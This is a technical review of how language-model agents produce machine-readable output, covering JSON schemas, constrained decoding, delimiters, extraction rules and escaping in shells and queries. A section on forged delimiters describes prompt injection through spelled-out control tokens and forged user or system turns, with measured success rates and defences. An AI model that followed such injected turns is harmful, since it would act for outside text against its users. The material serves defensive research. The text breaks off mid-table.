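# Machine-readable output from language model agents: delimiters, schemas, parsing failures and reliability

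## Why model output breaks programs, and the parts of an agent loop

A language model agent is a program that passes a task to a language model, reads its reply, carries out the actions it describes, and feeds the results back to the model until the task ends. Machine-readable output is the part of the reply that the program must interpret exactly, usually an object in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. Agents depend on it to edit files, query databases and send messages. But a model generates text piece by piece from a probability distribution, and this process does not guarantee the format the program needs.

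Take an agent that edits source code. A user wants a timeout raised from 30 seconds to 60, the program asks the model for a single JSON object describing the edit, and this comes back:

```
Sure, here is the edit you asked for:
{"path": "app/config.py", "old_text": "TIMEOUT = 30", "new_text": "TIMEOUT = 60"}
```

The object is correct. The file exists, it contains the old line, and the new line is the one the user wanted. A person reading the reply would hardly notice the extra sentence before the object, but a strict parser such as Python's `json.loads` takes the whole reply as input, finds a capital S where a JSON value has to begin, and raises an error: `Expecting value: line 1 column 1 (char 0)`. Unless the program catches that error, the agent stops and the file stays unchanged.

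### How the text comes about

Models work on tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in a fixed vocabulary: a word, part of a word, a run of punctuation. As Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, describe the process, the model computes a score (a logit) for every entry in the vocabulary, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampler picks one token. The chosen token joins the sequence and the calculation starts again. With logits $z_i$ and a setting called temperature, $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

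$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the first token of a reply is either an opening brace, with logit 4, or "Sure", with logit 1. At temperature 1, the brace has a probability of about 95 percent and "Sure" about 5 percent. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "Sure" falls to about 0.25 percent, and at temperature 2 it rises to about 18 percent. Many systems also offer top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability.

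This variation is harmless in most writing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two continuations of "Once upon a time", and both work as stories. The one sampled at temperature 1.0 has rivers that run backwards, and the one at 0.3 has a kingdom with a wise and just king. But when a program has to parse the output, one misplaced token can make a whole object unreadable.

Lowering the temperature only partly works, because it makes all output more repeatable, including mistakes. At temperature zero, called greedy decoding, the sampler always picks the most probable token. If the two logits above were swapped, greedy decoding would start the output with "Sure" every time.

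### The loop around the model

The repeated cycle of model reply, action and result is the agent loop, and the software that runs it is the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, definitions of the available tools, and the conversation so far.
2. The serving software turns the prompt into tokens, samples new tokens from the model and converts them back into text.
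3. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. If the reply is an ordinary message to the user, the turn is over.

A tool call names a function and gives its arguments. For the timeout edit, in the form that Codex handles, it would look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "name": "edit_file",
  "arguments": "{\"path\": \"app/config.py\", \"old_text\": \"TIMEOUT = 30\", \"new_text\": \"TIMEOUT = 60\"}",
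  "call_id": "call_17"
}
```

A model wrote part of this tool call, although it looks like an instruction from one program to another. The value of `arguments` is a string, which the harness must parse as JSON to get a path and two pieces of text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other code performs the operation that the model requests.

Before software processes it, the call may not look like JSON. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), the release post for a library that controls output formats, shows a raw reply in the format of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. It contains some reasoning, a sentence addressed to the user, and then a weather request in nested tags, with the city inside a tag for that parameter. Software has to find where the request begins and ends, using markers called delimiters, and convert it into the record above. Every tool call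 needs some conversion like this, even if the developer who receives the record never sees it.

Each reply matters more in an agent loop. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and the text of every call and result goes back into the prompt for the next one. Sypherd and Belle (2024) argue in *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* that chaining stochastic calls compounds the risk of failure, so that failure is nearly inevitable over long sequences. They ran no experiments, and how fast the risk grows depends on the error rate per call and on whether the harness can recover. Still, the way errors compound is enough to support their advice to treat each model call as a possible point of failure.

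### Parsing, schema validity and correctness

JSON has a few strict rules. An object is written in braces and contains pairs of names and values. Names are in double quotes, and values can be strings, numbers, true, false, null, lists or other objects. JSON doesn't allow comments or a comma after the last item. Inside a string, a double quote or backslash must have a backslash before it, and a line break must be written as the two characters `\n`. These string rules make file editing difficult for an agent, because source code is full of quotes, backslashes and line breaks, and the model has to escape each one while copying the old text exactly.

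JSON on its own leaves open which fields an object has. JSON Schema, itself written in JSON, is the standard language for stating that. A schema for the edit call could be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "path": {"type": "string"},
    "old_text": {"type": "string"},
    "new_text": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["path", "old_text", "new_text"],
  "additionalProperties": false
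}
```

All three fields must be present, each must hold a string, and the last line rules out any other fields. A validator is code that compares a finished object with a schema like this one and reports any mismatches.

An edit call must therefore parse as JSON, satisfy the schema, and have the right content for the task.

| Arguments the model wrote | Parses | Satisfies the schema | Right content |
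|---|---|---|---|
| `{"path": "app/config.py", "old_text": "TIMEOUT = 30", "new_text": "TIMEOUT = 60",}` | no | – | – |
| `{"path": "app/config.py", "old": "TIMEOUT = 30", "new": "TIMEOUT = 60"}` | yes | no | – |
| `{"path": "app/config.py", "old_text": "TIMEOUT = 30", "new_text": "TIMEOUT = 600"}` | yes | yes | no |
| `{"path": "app/config.py", "old_text": "TIMEOUT = 30", "new_text": "TIMEOUT = 60"}` | yes | yes | yes |

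The trailing comma in the first row raises an error immediately. The wrong field names in the second row get past the parser, but a validator catches them. In the third row, an extra zero turns one minute into ten, which no general-purpose check will catch. The edit tool can detect some wrong content, such as old text that does not occur in the file, but it cannot detect that a number differs from the one the user intended.

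Vendors sometimes blur the difference between output that matches a schema and output that is correct. In *Structured outputs in vLLM* (2025), Red Hat promises "syntactically and semantically valid JSON" from schema enforcement, which is true only if "semantically" means that the fields and types match the schema. OpenAI is more careful in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), which notes that a model can still make mistakes inside the values, such as a wrong step in an equation.

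The more constraints a schema includes, the more errors it can catch. OpenAI's post includes a database tool whose schema allows one table name, seven column names and six comparison operators, so a call that asks for an invented column fails validation. The user in that example wants orders from May of last year that arrived late. The schema cannot check whether the model picks the right year or compares the delivery date with the expected date. Similarly, the file-editing schema could list every file in the project as a permitted value of `path`. That would exclude files that do not exist, but the agent could still edit the wrong file.

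### Asking, checking and enforcing

The simplest way to get a format is to ask for it in the prompt, with a description, a schema or a few examples. This can fail, as in an example from Red Hat's article where a program needs one of the words red, blue or green, and the model answers, "While I don't see color, I think green is a lovely option." The reply contains a valid answer, but code that compares the whole reply with the three permitted words will reject it. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that, in their own work building applications, replies often deviate from instructions, so developers end up writing complicated parsing code. Changing to another model can break that code, because models differ in the formats they tend to produce. They also tested a less strict approach, in which the model first answers in ordinary language and is then told to convert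 its answer into the target format.

A harness can also check the finished reply with a parser and a validator, and request a new one if it fails. This works with any model, including one that the developer can reach only through a provider's interface. However, each failure adds a delay and another model call, and retrying does not improve the first attempt.

The remaining method, constrained decoding, works during generation. At each step, the serving software gives zero probability to every token that would break the grammar or schema. In the opening example, the model could not have written "Sure" and would have had to start with the object. OpenAI names two exceptions to its guarantee: the model may refuse an unsafe request, or the reply may hit a length limit or another stop condition before the object is complete. Constrained decoding makes the output parse and match the schema, but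 it does not ensure that the content is correct, so a harness that uses it still needs some checks of its own.

Enforcing a format requires access to the sampling step. People who run open-weight models on their own machines have that access. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *OpenAI: Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* that tools such as jsonformer and the grammars in llama.cpp could guarantee a schema for such models before OpenAI did. Customers of a closed model had to wait for the provider to offer it.

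### From Action lines to grammars, 2022 to 2026

Early agents relied on text conventions. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM alternate between written thoughts and actions, with results from a simple Wikipedia interface in between. The model had three actions, `search[entity]`, `lookup[string]` and `finish[answer]`, and it learned the notation from worked examples in the prompt, six for a set of multi-step questions and three for a fact-checking task. The researchers sorted failed runs on the questions into categories for faulty reasoning, useless search results, hallucination and ambiguous labels, but had none for malformed actions. In one recurring failure, the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, which were still perfectly readable.

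Function calling moved the convention from the prompt into the model's training. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (13 June 2023) announced two models fine-tuned to recognise when a call was needed and to write its arguments as JSON. Developers described the functions to the models in JSON Schema. Willison called function calling "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". Training made well-formed calls more likely but did not guarantee them.

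OpenAI introduced JSON mode on 6 November 2023 in *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023). Developers turned it on with a new request parameter, `response_format`. OpenAI said it ensured that the reply was a syntactically correct JSON object, but Willison later wrote that neither JSON mode nor function calling had guaranteed valid JSON. JSON mode also did not enforce a schema, so an object with the wrong fields could pass.

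OpenAI closed that gap on 6 August 2024 with Structured Outputs. Developers turn on constrained decoding against their schema by adding `strict: true` to a tool definition or response format, a setting usually called strict mode. OpenAI reported that training alone brought its newest model to 93 percent on an internal benchmark of complex schemas, which it judged too low for dependable applications, and that constrained decoding raised the score to 100 percent. The feature accepted only a subset of JSON Schema, and at launch it did not work with parallel function calls, where the model requests several tools at once.

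Fifteen months later, Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a public beta on 14 November 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, covering both JSON replies and tool calls. The feature became generally available on 4 February 2026 for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Not every harness turns such features on. In January 2026, Bolin printed tool definitions for Codex, OpenAI's own agent, that set `strict` to false for the shell and planning tools. Bolin does not explain why.

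A schema for one object leaves out much of what an agent writes, since a single reply can mix reasoning, prose and several tool calls. The XGrammar-2 paper by Li and colleagues, from January 2026, handles this by switching modes. The model writes freely until it produces a registered tag, such as one that opens a call to a named function. The grammar for that function's arguments then applies until the call closes, and free text resumes. Red Hat had already described a similar switch between free text and schema-bound calls in June 2025, in the open-source serving engine vLLM. XGrammar-2, which MLC released on 4 May 2026, extended it to the whole reply, including the reasoning section, and serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang have built it in. XGrammar's documentation, *Tool Calling and Reasoning*, now lists twenty model-specific reply styles, five of them for DeepSeek models.

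## Delimiters: finding the machine-readable part of a reply

Before a harness can parse a tool call, it has to extract the call from the reply, which may also contain reasoning, a remark to the user or a second call. The code that does this, called the extractor, looks for delimiters. The choice of delimiter affects how much the model has to escape and determines what goes wrong when a call's content includes the delimiter.

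### Five kinds of delimiter

A code fence is a line of three backticks, often followed by the name of a language. A second line of three backticks closes the block, and the extractor takes the text in between, usually with a regular expression. Models write fences readily, often unrequested, because Markdown is so common in their training data. If a reply has two fenced blocks, such as a test command and then an edit, the extractor has to choose between them. A fence inside the content is a worse problem. If an agent writes a README with a fenced installation example, an extractor that stops at the first closing fence saves only part of the file. One of the output formats in *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026), for agents that operate graphical interfaces, instructs the model to put calls in a fenced Python block and never to include a fence in an argument value. That rule is workable for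 an agent that clicks buttons but would hinder one that maintains documentation.

XML-like tags put a name at both ends of a value, as in `<path>` and `</path>`. The extractor reads from the opening tag to the closing one, so it ignores text around the call, and one call can hold several named values. A missing or misspelt closing tag breaks the extraction. A real XML parser would also fail on ordinary code such as `a < b && c`, because XML reserves `<` and `&`. An extractor for code therefore works better if it searches for the tags as plain strings and leaves the text between them unparsed.

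Labelled lines, such as those starting with `Action:`, go back to the ReAct prompts of 2022. The extractor looks for the label and takes the rest of the line, so the value can't contain line breaks. A simple match also fails if the model puts the label in bold. The model may also keep writing after its action and make up the `Observation:` line, which only the harness should write. Harnesses can prevent this by setting that label as a stop sequence. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, the `Action:` line only describes the decision briefly, and the call itself goes in a code block or the provider's own tool-call format.

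Coding agents often use search-and-replace blocks, whose markers resemble the ones Git leaves in a file after a merge conflict:

```
app/config.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
TIMEOUT = 30
=======
TIMEOUT = 60
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The extractor splits the block at the marker lines, looks for the first part (the old text) in the file and replaces it with the second. This fails when the model gets a space wrong in the old text, or when the old text occurs twice in the file. It can also fail on valid Markdown files, where a row of equals signs may underline a heading and be mistaken for a marker. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a page on a benchmark of 225 programming exercises, reports the share of problems on which a model complies with the required edit format ("edit format accuracy") separately from the share it solves. This makes it easier to tell whether a model is failing at programming or at following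 the format.

Special tokens are vocabulary entries that the model's developer reserves for structure. Each is a single integer in the token sequence, so serving software can recognise it without searching text. In principle, no content from a user, web page or source file can produce one, but the distinction between special tokens and ordinary text gets lost when software converts between tokens and text. Developers who use a model through an API cannot add their own special tokens, because the model has to learn them in training.

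### The same edit in JSON and in tags

Suppose the timeout edit from the previous section also adds a second line to the file, a template for log messages. As JSON, the call looks like this:

```json
{"path": "app/config.py", "old_text": "TIMEOUT = 30", "new_text": "TIMEOUT = 60\nLOG_LINE = \"timeout\\t{}\\n\""}
```

With tags, the same call is:

```
<edit_file>
<path>app/config.py</path>
<old_text>TIMEOUT = 30</old_text>
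<new_text>TIMEOUT = 60
LOG_LINE = "timeout\t{}\n"</new_text>
</edit_file>
```

The JSON version has two sequences that look like line breaks. The first, `\n`, stands for the real break between the two lines of code. The last, `\\n`, stands for a backslash and the letter n, which belong to the Python string. If the model drops one of those two backslashes, the object still parses and satisfies the schema, but the file has a real line break inside a Python string and won't run. In the tagged version, the model writes the code exactly as it should appear in the file. The one small ambiguity is whether a line break right after `<new_text>` belongs to the file, so the extractor needs a rule for it.

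Escaping code for JSON quickly becomes burdensome. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, a post by the makers of the open-source coding assistant Aider, gives the line `print("On Windows use \"C:\\\"")` as an example that is "pretty painful and error prone" to wrap as JSON. The line has four backslashes, and its JSON form needs twelve. *SWE-AGILE* (2026), which describes a framework for software agents, uses XML-like tags because code inside JSON arguments needs several levels of escaping, which often causes syntax errors, particularly with weaker models.

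In Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks*, the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote worse code through function calls than in plain Markdown, and followed the format less reliably. *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON* (Willison, 2024) cites later results, each averaged over five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 60.5 percent of tasks when it returned code in Markdown and 54.1 percent in JSON, and DeepSeek-Coder V2 fell from 60.6 to 51.1 percent. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o hardly changed, from 60.0 to 59.6 percent.

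Newer models cope much better. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on shell commands full of quotes, backslashes and line breaks, and checked the exact files each command left behind. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google succeeded 95.4 to 99.3 percent of the time when the whole reply was the command, and 85.7 to 98.0 percent when the command was inside the provider's own tool call. In the tool call, Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate was 10 percentage points lower and Claude Opus 4.8's was 2.6 points higher. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Escaping causes small and uneven losses for the strongest models of 2026, and is still a problem for smaller ones.

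Some recent notations avoid most of this escaping by writing strings as raw text. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model built to run agents on a user's own device, which writes text and numbers as they are and uses JSON only for lists and objects. vLLM documents a similar rule for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in which string arguments are raw text and all other types are JSON. With either model, developers should therefore give source code its own string parameter, because code inside a list of edits would still need JSON escaping.

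### Rules for extracting an object

When the call is a JSON object with no markers around it, the braces have to serve as delimiters. Four common rules for finding the object treat the same replies differently. The strictest requires the whole reply to be JSON. A slightly looser rule first removes a code fence if it encloses the whole reply. The third takes the span from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, and the fourth tries each opening brace in turn until an object parses.

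| Reply | Whole reply must be JSON | Strip an outer fence | First to last brace | First object that parses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object alone | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| The object in a fence | rejected | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| A sentence, then the object | rejected | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| A sentence that mentions `{}`, then the object | rejected | rejected | rejected | returns the empty `{}` |
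| Two objects in a row | rejected | rejected | rejected | returns only the first |

In November 2026, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues found that the choice can decide the result of an experiment (*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, 2026). They studied whether agents that share a key-value store will use each other's results when no prompt mentions other agents. Each run, which they call a world, had four agents, two of which held complementary halves of one calculation. At every step, an agent had to answer with one JSON object naming an operation, such as reading a key or submitting an answer. If a reply did not parse, the software sent the same request once more, and a second failure ended the agent. The researchers excluded every world that lost one of the two interdependent agents in this way.

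A second researcher rebuilt the whole environment from a written protocol, without seeing the original code. The original extractor took everything from the first brace to the last. The rebuilt extractor at first accepted a reply only if it was a single JSON value, with or without a code fence around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote prose before its object, and the rebuilt extractor rejected 309 of its replies, all for that reason. The original extractor would have accepted 308 of them. The rejections ended 138 agents early, and all 50 of the model's worlds dropped out of the data.

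In a later phase, with the looser extractor and the original prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 had no worlds excluded, and agents read each other's entries in all 50. We can't infer from this what would have happened in the excluded worlds, because the prompt wording had also changed, and most other models coordinated less under the earlier wording. The 308 out of 309 figure is firmer, since it comes from applying two rules to the same replies. Without checking the raw logs, a reader of the first results would have had no data on a model that coordinated in every world of the later phase.

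The looser rule also caused failures, because the span from first to last brace is not valid JSON when it covers several objects. In that later phase, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini produced 235 and 183 invalid replies. Every one held at least two JSON objects, and one held sixteen. GPT-5.4 lost 49 of its 50 worlds. An extractor that kept the first object would have accepted these replies, but only the first action would have run where the model had chained several. In at least one reply, the model had also made up the store's answer and continued from it.

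These multi-object replies depended on the route the requests took. The original environment used the same prompts but reached OpenAI through a different gateway, and it recorded no such replies in 897 steps of GPT-5.4 and 690 of GPT-5.4-mini. Abrahamsson and colleagues then sent the same fifty GPT-5.4-mini requests through OpenAI's own interface and through the routing service OpenRouter. OpenAI's interface returned no multi-object replies, while OpenRouter returned seven in one pass and eight in another. They did not find the cause, but the difference means that an extractor can pass its tests on one route and fail on another.

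A strict extractor discards good replies. A loose one can make the agent act on text that was never a call, such as an example the model quotes only to reject it, and this mistake is worse if the agent can change files. A sensible compromise is to extract loosely, check every candidate against the schema, and treat more than one valid candidate as an error unless the format allows several calls.

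### Bölük's five interfaces to one puzzle

If surrounding text and nesting cause so much trouble, a very plain notation might work better than a proper tool call. The security researcher Can Bölük (2026), in *The Minutiae of Tool-calling*, tried this in August 2026 with a small game. The model has to find a five-digit code. It can compare a digit with the secret one at a given position and learn whether it is too low, exact or too high. It has 24 turns and two attempts at the full code. A binary search on all five positions at once takes about 17 comparisons, so the puzzle itself is easy. What varied was the interface:

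| Interface | What the model writes to make comparisons |
|---|---|
| Naive | one call per comparison, with a position and a digit |
| Batch | one call with a list of objects, each with a position and a digit |
| Exec | one call with a list of integers, where 27 means position 2, digit 7 |
| Vector | one call with a full five-digit code, which returns a result for every position |
| Emoji | no tool call, only a magnifying-glass emoji followed by `2=7` |

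In the emoji version, the model submits its answer by writing a key emoji and the code. The harness searches the reply for those two patterns and ignores everything else.

The emoji protocol won all ten games. Exec won seven out of ten on Luna, which Bölük does not count as a frontier model. Anthropic's Opus also won all ten games with tool calls, but it used two to three times as many tokens as the emoji version. With the batch interface, Opus lost one game in ten because a reply contained no call.

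Bölük's explanation is that a flat parameter can hold plain text up to a reserved closing marker, while a list or an object has to be valid JSON inside the call. Training on tool use also favours simple arguments, so it helps little with packed values such as 27 for "position 2, digit 7". The emoji notation has nothing to nest or escape, and if a model writes `2->7` instead of `2=7`, the harness can easily correct it.

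The explanation fits what Aider and *SWE-AGILE* report about escaping, but the game is weak evidence for it. If two interfaces were equally reliable and lost three games out of twenty between them, all three losses would fall on the same interface about one time in five. The interfaces also differ in more than notation. A vector call returns five comparisons and a naive call returns one, so the win rate depends on both the reliability of the format and the efficiency of the search. Bölük does not recommend emoji for real products, and says that native tool calls are better once an agent has ten tools instead of two. Developers can still easily use flat parameters and a forgiving extractor within ordinary tool calls.

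### When the content contains the delimiter

A collision occurs when the content of a call includes the delimiter that should end it. The README with a code fence is one case. The documentation of vLLM's parser for Kimi K3 lists another as a known limitation. If a string argument contains the text of the marker that closes an argument, the parser cannot distinguish that text from the real marker. It stops at the first match and cuts the value short.

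The parser cannot distinguish a real Kimi K3 marker from the same characters spelled out in ordinary tokens, because it works on text that the software has already converted back from tokens. The real markers are built from special tokens, so the two sequences have different integers, but they look identical as text. The problem will be rare in most work, but it would affect an agent running on Kimi K3 that had to rewrite the parser's own documentation, where the closing marker appears as an example.

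Programmers have several old ways to handle delimiter collisions, most of them designed for text written by a program. Some are much harder for a model to use than for a program.

Escaping is the most general remedy. The writer prefixes or replaces every character that could end the value, and the parser reverses the change. This always works if the writer makes no mistakes, but a model has to escape every quote and backslash in a long file, and has to undo the escaping when it reads its own earlier calls.

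A random marker avoids this. For each request, the harness generates a string such as `END_7f3a9c21` and tells the model to close its block with it. Eight random hexadecimal digits allow about 4.3 billion combinations, so a file that existed before the request will almost certainly not contain the marker. The content needs no escaping. But the model has to copy a meaningless string exactly, and the block is lost if one character is wrong. Models can also confuse markers with content. In a small pilot by Li and colleagues, where the models filled in typed operations instead of writing shell commands, 11 of 36 programs failed, most often because the model had copied into the file the delimiters that surrounded the text in its instructions.

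A length prefix gives the length of a value before the value begins, as in `12:TIMEOUT = 30`. The parser reads twelve characters and doesn't look for a closing marker, so nothing in the value can be mistaken for one. Programs can count the characters easily, but a model would have to write the length of a file before writing the file itself. It would also have to give that length in characters, although it works in tokens that cover several characters each. If the count is off by one, the parser starts reading everything after the value in the wrong place. Length prefixes therefore suit text that software passes on, but not text that a model writes.

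Special tokens are the easiest delimiters for the model in ordinary use, since it writes one familiar token and escapes nothing. They cause problems when the model has to work with the markers as text, for example to edit a chat template. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested this by putting a block of each model's own markers into a user message and asking the model to copy it exactly. With standard software, the five open-weight models they tested succeeded only 6.8 percent of the time, because reproducing a marker can mean producing the real token, which ends the turn.

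Deleting the markers, replacing them with a placeholder, and swapping their characters for look-alikes are common ways to clean such text, but each reduced the copying score to zero. When Yang and colleagues instead encoded the block so that the model received the markers as ordinary tokens, the score rose to 74.0 percent. The test used synthetic blocks, so it shows the effect of each remedy but not how often agents encounter such text.

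### Forged delimiters

The same fault becomes a security problem when someone causes the collision on purpose. The web pages, emails and program output that an agent reads all enter its prompt, which the model processes as one sequence of tokens. A few special tokens mark where the user's message ends or where a tool result begins. If outside text can produce those tokens, it can end its own section and start another, and the model may treat what follows as an instruction from the user. If an agent quotes outside text in its reply, a loose extractor can also match text that resembles a tool call, and the agent may then run it.

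To check how easily this can happen, Yang and colleagues took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and tested the 256 that had a chat template, at least one control token and a tokenizer they could load. All 256 tokenizers converted the text of a marker in a user message into the real control token. The usual advice is to switch on a setting meant to stop this conversion, but 56.6 percent of the tokenizers remained vulnerable with it on. The setting covers only tokens that the developer has registered as special, and many developers had left out the markers for tool calls and reasoning. With the setting on, 84.7 percent of the Qwen models remained vulnerable, but none of the Meta, Google or OpenAI models in the sample did.

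Yang and colleagues' defence prevents message text from being converted into control tokens. A tokenizer normally looks up markers in a table before it splits the rest of the text into pieces. The defence empties that table for all message content, and the template inserts the control tokens directly as integers. If outside text spells out a marker, it reaches the model unchanged but is tokenized as ordinary text. Accuracy on normal tasks was almost unchanged, at 88.9 percent with the defence and 89.1 percent without it.

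vLLM's support for Kimi K3 separates real markers from quoted ones in a similar way. Most models come with a template that renders the whole conversation as text, which the tokenizer then converts to tokens. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here*, that model instead uses a Python program that builds the token sequence directly. The program gives the markers their special tokens and encodes text from users and tools as ordinary content. A comment in vLLM's code explains that this has to happen in one step, because if the software first produced a string and converted it later, a real marker and a quoted one would look the same.

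This guarantee covers only tokens, so the model can still mistake text that looks like a boundary for a real one. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, an injected instruction with no marker succeeded 62.5 percent of the time, averaged over the five models. It succeeded 93.0 percent of the time with misspelt markers that produced no control tokens, and 99.9 percent with a user turn forged with real control tokens. Their encoding reduced the last figure only to 92.8 percent, and it raised the success rate of forged system messages from 46.9 to 68.0 percent.

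The encoding helped more when the prompt also had its own defence, a sentence telling the models to treat the user message as data. On Llama 3.1 8B, that sentence alone cut the plain injection's success rate to 4.1 percent, but a forged turn still succeeded 98.3 percent of the time. Adding the new encoding lowered the forged turn's success rate to 50.0 percent. On Ministral 3 8B, the encoding lowered it from 99.0 to 23.3 percent. The rates are weak evidence about frontier models, because the five models tested had at most 31 billion parameters and the added sentence's effect varied widely between them. The results still support combining the encoding with other defences, since it adds almost no overhead.

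Escaping outside text can also help, if it changes the characters used in the delimiter. Many applications fill in their prompts with Handlebars, a web template language that escapes HTML by default. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) shows that this escaping changes angle brackets, which disables markers made from them, but leaves labels with colons and Markdown headings unchanged. In 5,760 trials with four models, escaping protected only against the kinds of marker it altered. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly every attack with or without escaping.

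Another approach is to label outside text and train the model to distrust it. The training data for *Muse Glimmer 30B* wraps external tool results in a security notice and untrusted-content markers. It also presents tool output in many styles, including tags, code fences and `Observation:` labels, so the model can handle different harnesses. Security labels rely on the model's judgement, and fixed ones can be copied. A harness can at least make them hard to imitate exactly by adding a random string. This adds no work for the model because software writes both the opening and closing markers.

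### Keeping control fields apart from content

A harness can also reduce the harm by not searching free text for commands. *Control-Data Flow Separation* (Zhang, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) divides every reply into two parts. The first is a small typed object with the fields that steer the program, such as which agent acts next or whether to stop. A validator checks this object against a fixed list of permitted values. The second is an ordinary message, which other agents may read but the program never searches for instructions.

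A September 2026 experiment tested the idea on a problem that involved no attacker. In one task, a lead agent sent sections of a scientific paper to three workers and combined their comments into a review. An automatic optimizer, itself a language model, kept rewriting the agents' prompts to improve the reviews. When the format instructions were part of the editable prompt, the optimizer rewrote those too. The parser then rejected the replies, and by the end no run finished properly. When the format instructions were in a separate, frozen part of the prompt, all runs finished, though some needed a retry. A smaller test, with twelve papers and one run per model family, gave the same completion rates of zero and 100 percent for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

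The security benefit comes from having the program read only the delimited part of a reply. A sentence from a web page can no longer pass for a routing command just because an agent quotes it elsewhere in the reply. The sentence can still mislead the model into choosing the wrong worker or stopping early, because both are permitted values. The list of permitted actions should therefore contain only what the task needs, to limit what a misled model can do.

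### Well-formed values in a shell or a database

A value that the harness extracts correctly may still be misread when a tool places it inside a shell command or a database query, because both have their own delimiters. The surname O'Brien is a valid JSON string, but if a program pastes it between single quotes in a query, the apostrophe ends the text early. Inside double quotes, Bash runs any text between backticks as a command. One QuoteBench task is to create a file that contains the word `date` in backticks, but the obvious command writes today's date into the file instead.

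Li and colleagues measured how much one such step can reduce success. They took the commands that eight model configurations had already written for 56 tasks and ran each one both directly and through an additional shell, which received the command between double quotes, without escaping. This can happen when a tool forwards a command to a remote machine or a container. Success was 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points lower through the additional shell, although the commands were the same. Naively pasting the commands into a JSON string caused a similar loss of 51.8 to 66.1 points. With correct escaping at the point of insertion, all 448 commands gave the same result as when they ran directly.

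Telling the models about the extra shell also helped, and six of the eight configurations recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points. But the rewritten commands failed more often when no extra shell was present, so this works only if the prompt describes the harness correctly. Escaping in the harness is simpler and doesn't require the model to adapt. Harnesses also can't rely on exit codes to detect the damage, because in a separate set of runs, 23.4 to 47.0 percent of the failed executions reported success and left the wrong files behind.

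The safest approach is to keep values separate from the command. Most database libraries accept a query with placeholders and take the values separately, and most programming languages can start a program with a list of arguments, without a shell. An apostrophe or backtick in a value is then treated as an ordinary character, whoever wrote it. The tool must still check whether the action itself is allowed, because a well-formed string can still be a path that leads out of the project folder.

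## How models break a format they were only asked to follow

When a harness only asks for a format in the prompt, the model can still write something different. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) gives the most detailed account of these failures. In August 2026, Verma collected 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models and sorted the 1,126 failures by cause. The most common fault was a code fence around the object, which the prompt had forbidden. Removing the fence repaired fewer than half of those replies.

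### Three steps and a strict validator

Verma's pipeline answers a question in three steps, each with its own schema. The first step lists the people, places or organisations in the question and gives each one an identifier, such as `manchester_united`. The second writes facts about them and a short note on how well the facts cover the question. The third gives an answer, the identifiers that support it and a confidence level. The questions come from the public datasets HotpotQA, where the answer depends on combining several Wikipedia passages, and FinanceBench, which covers company finances.

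The schemas use Pydantic, a Python library that generates a JSON Schema from a class definition and validates replies against it. An identifier must start with a lowercase letter, followed by 2 to 30 lowercase letters, digits or underscores. The answer and each fact can have at most 400 characters, and the coverage note can have at most 250. Other fields accept only values from a fixed list or numbers within a range.

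The system prompt contained the schema and an instruction to return only the JSON, without code fences or prose. The validator took the whole reply as input, which is the strictest of the extraction rules in the previous section. If a reply failed, the harness sent the error message back to the model for another attempt, up to three times. A perfect run therefore takes three attempts, and no run can take more than twelve. Pydantic ignores extra fields by default, so they did not count as failures. Verma used neither constrained decoding nor the providers' structured-output features.

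### Seven kinds of failure

Pydantic's error messages are a poor guide to the cause of a failure. A fenced object and an empty reply both produce a parsing error, while a schema copied back by the model produces an error about missing fields. Verma therefore wrote a two-stage classifier. The first stage checks the raw text in order for: a code fence at the start, at least 20 characters of prose before the object, and an object whose top-level keys include two or more JSON Schema keywords. The first match decides the category. If nothing matches, the second stage assigns a category from Pydantic's error type, using the most frequent type if there are several errors.

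| Failure | Count | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in a code fence | 681 | 60.5% | three backticks and the word `json`, then the object |
| Length limit broken | 263 | 23.4% | an answer of 417 characters, with a limit of 400 |
| Pattern mismatch | 126 | 11.2% | the identifier `888_7th_avenue`, which starts with a digit |
| Schema returned instead of data | 38 | 3.4% | `{"properties": {"answer": {"type": "string"}}, "required": ["answer"]}` |
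| Prose before the object | 9 | 0.8% | "Here is the JSON you asked for:", then the object |
| Value outside a fixed list | 8 | 0.7% | `"entity_type": "city"`, where the list has `"place"` |
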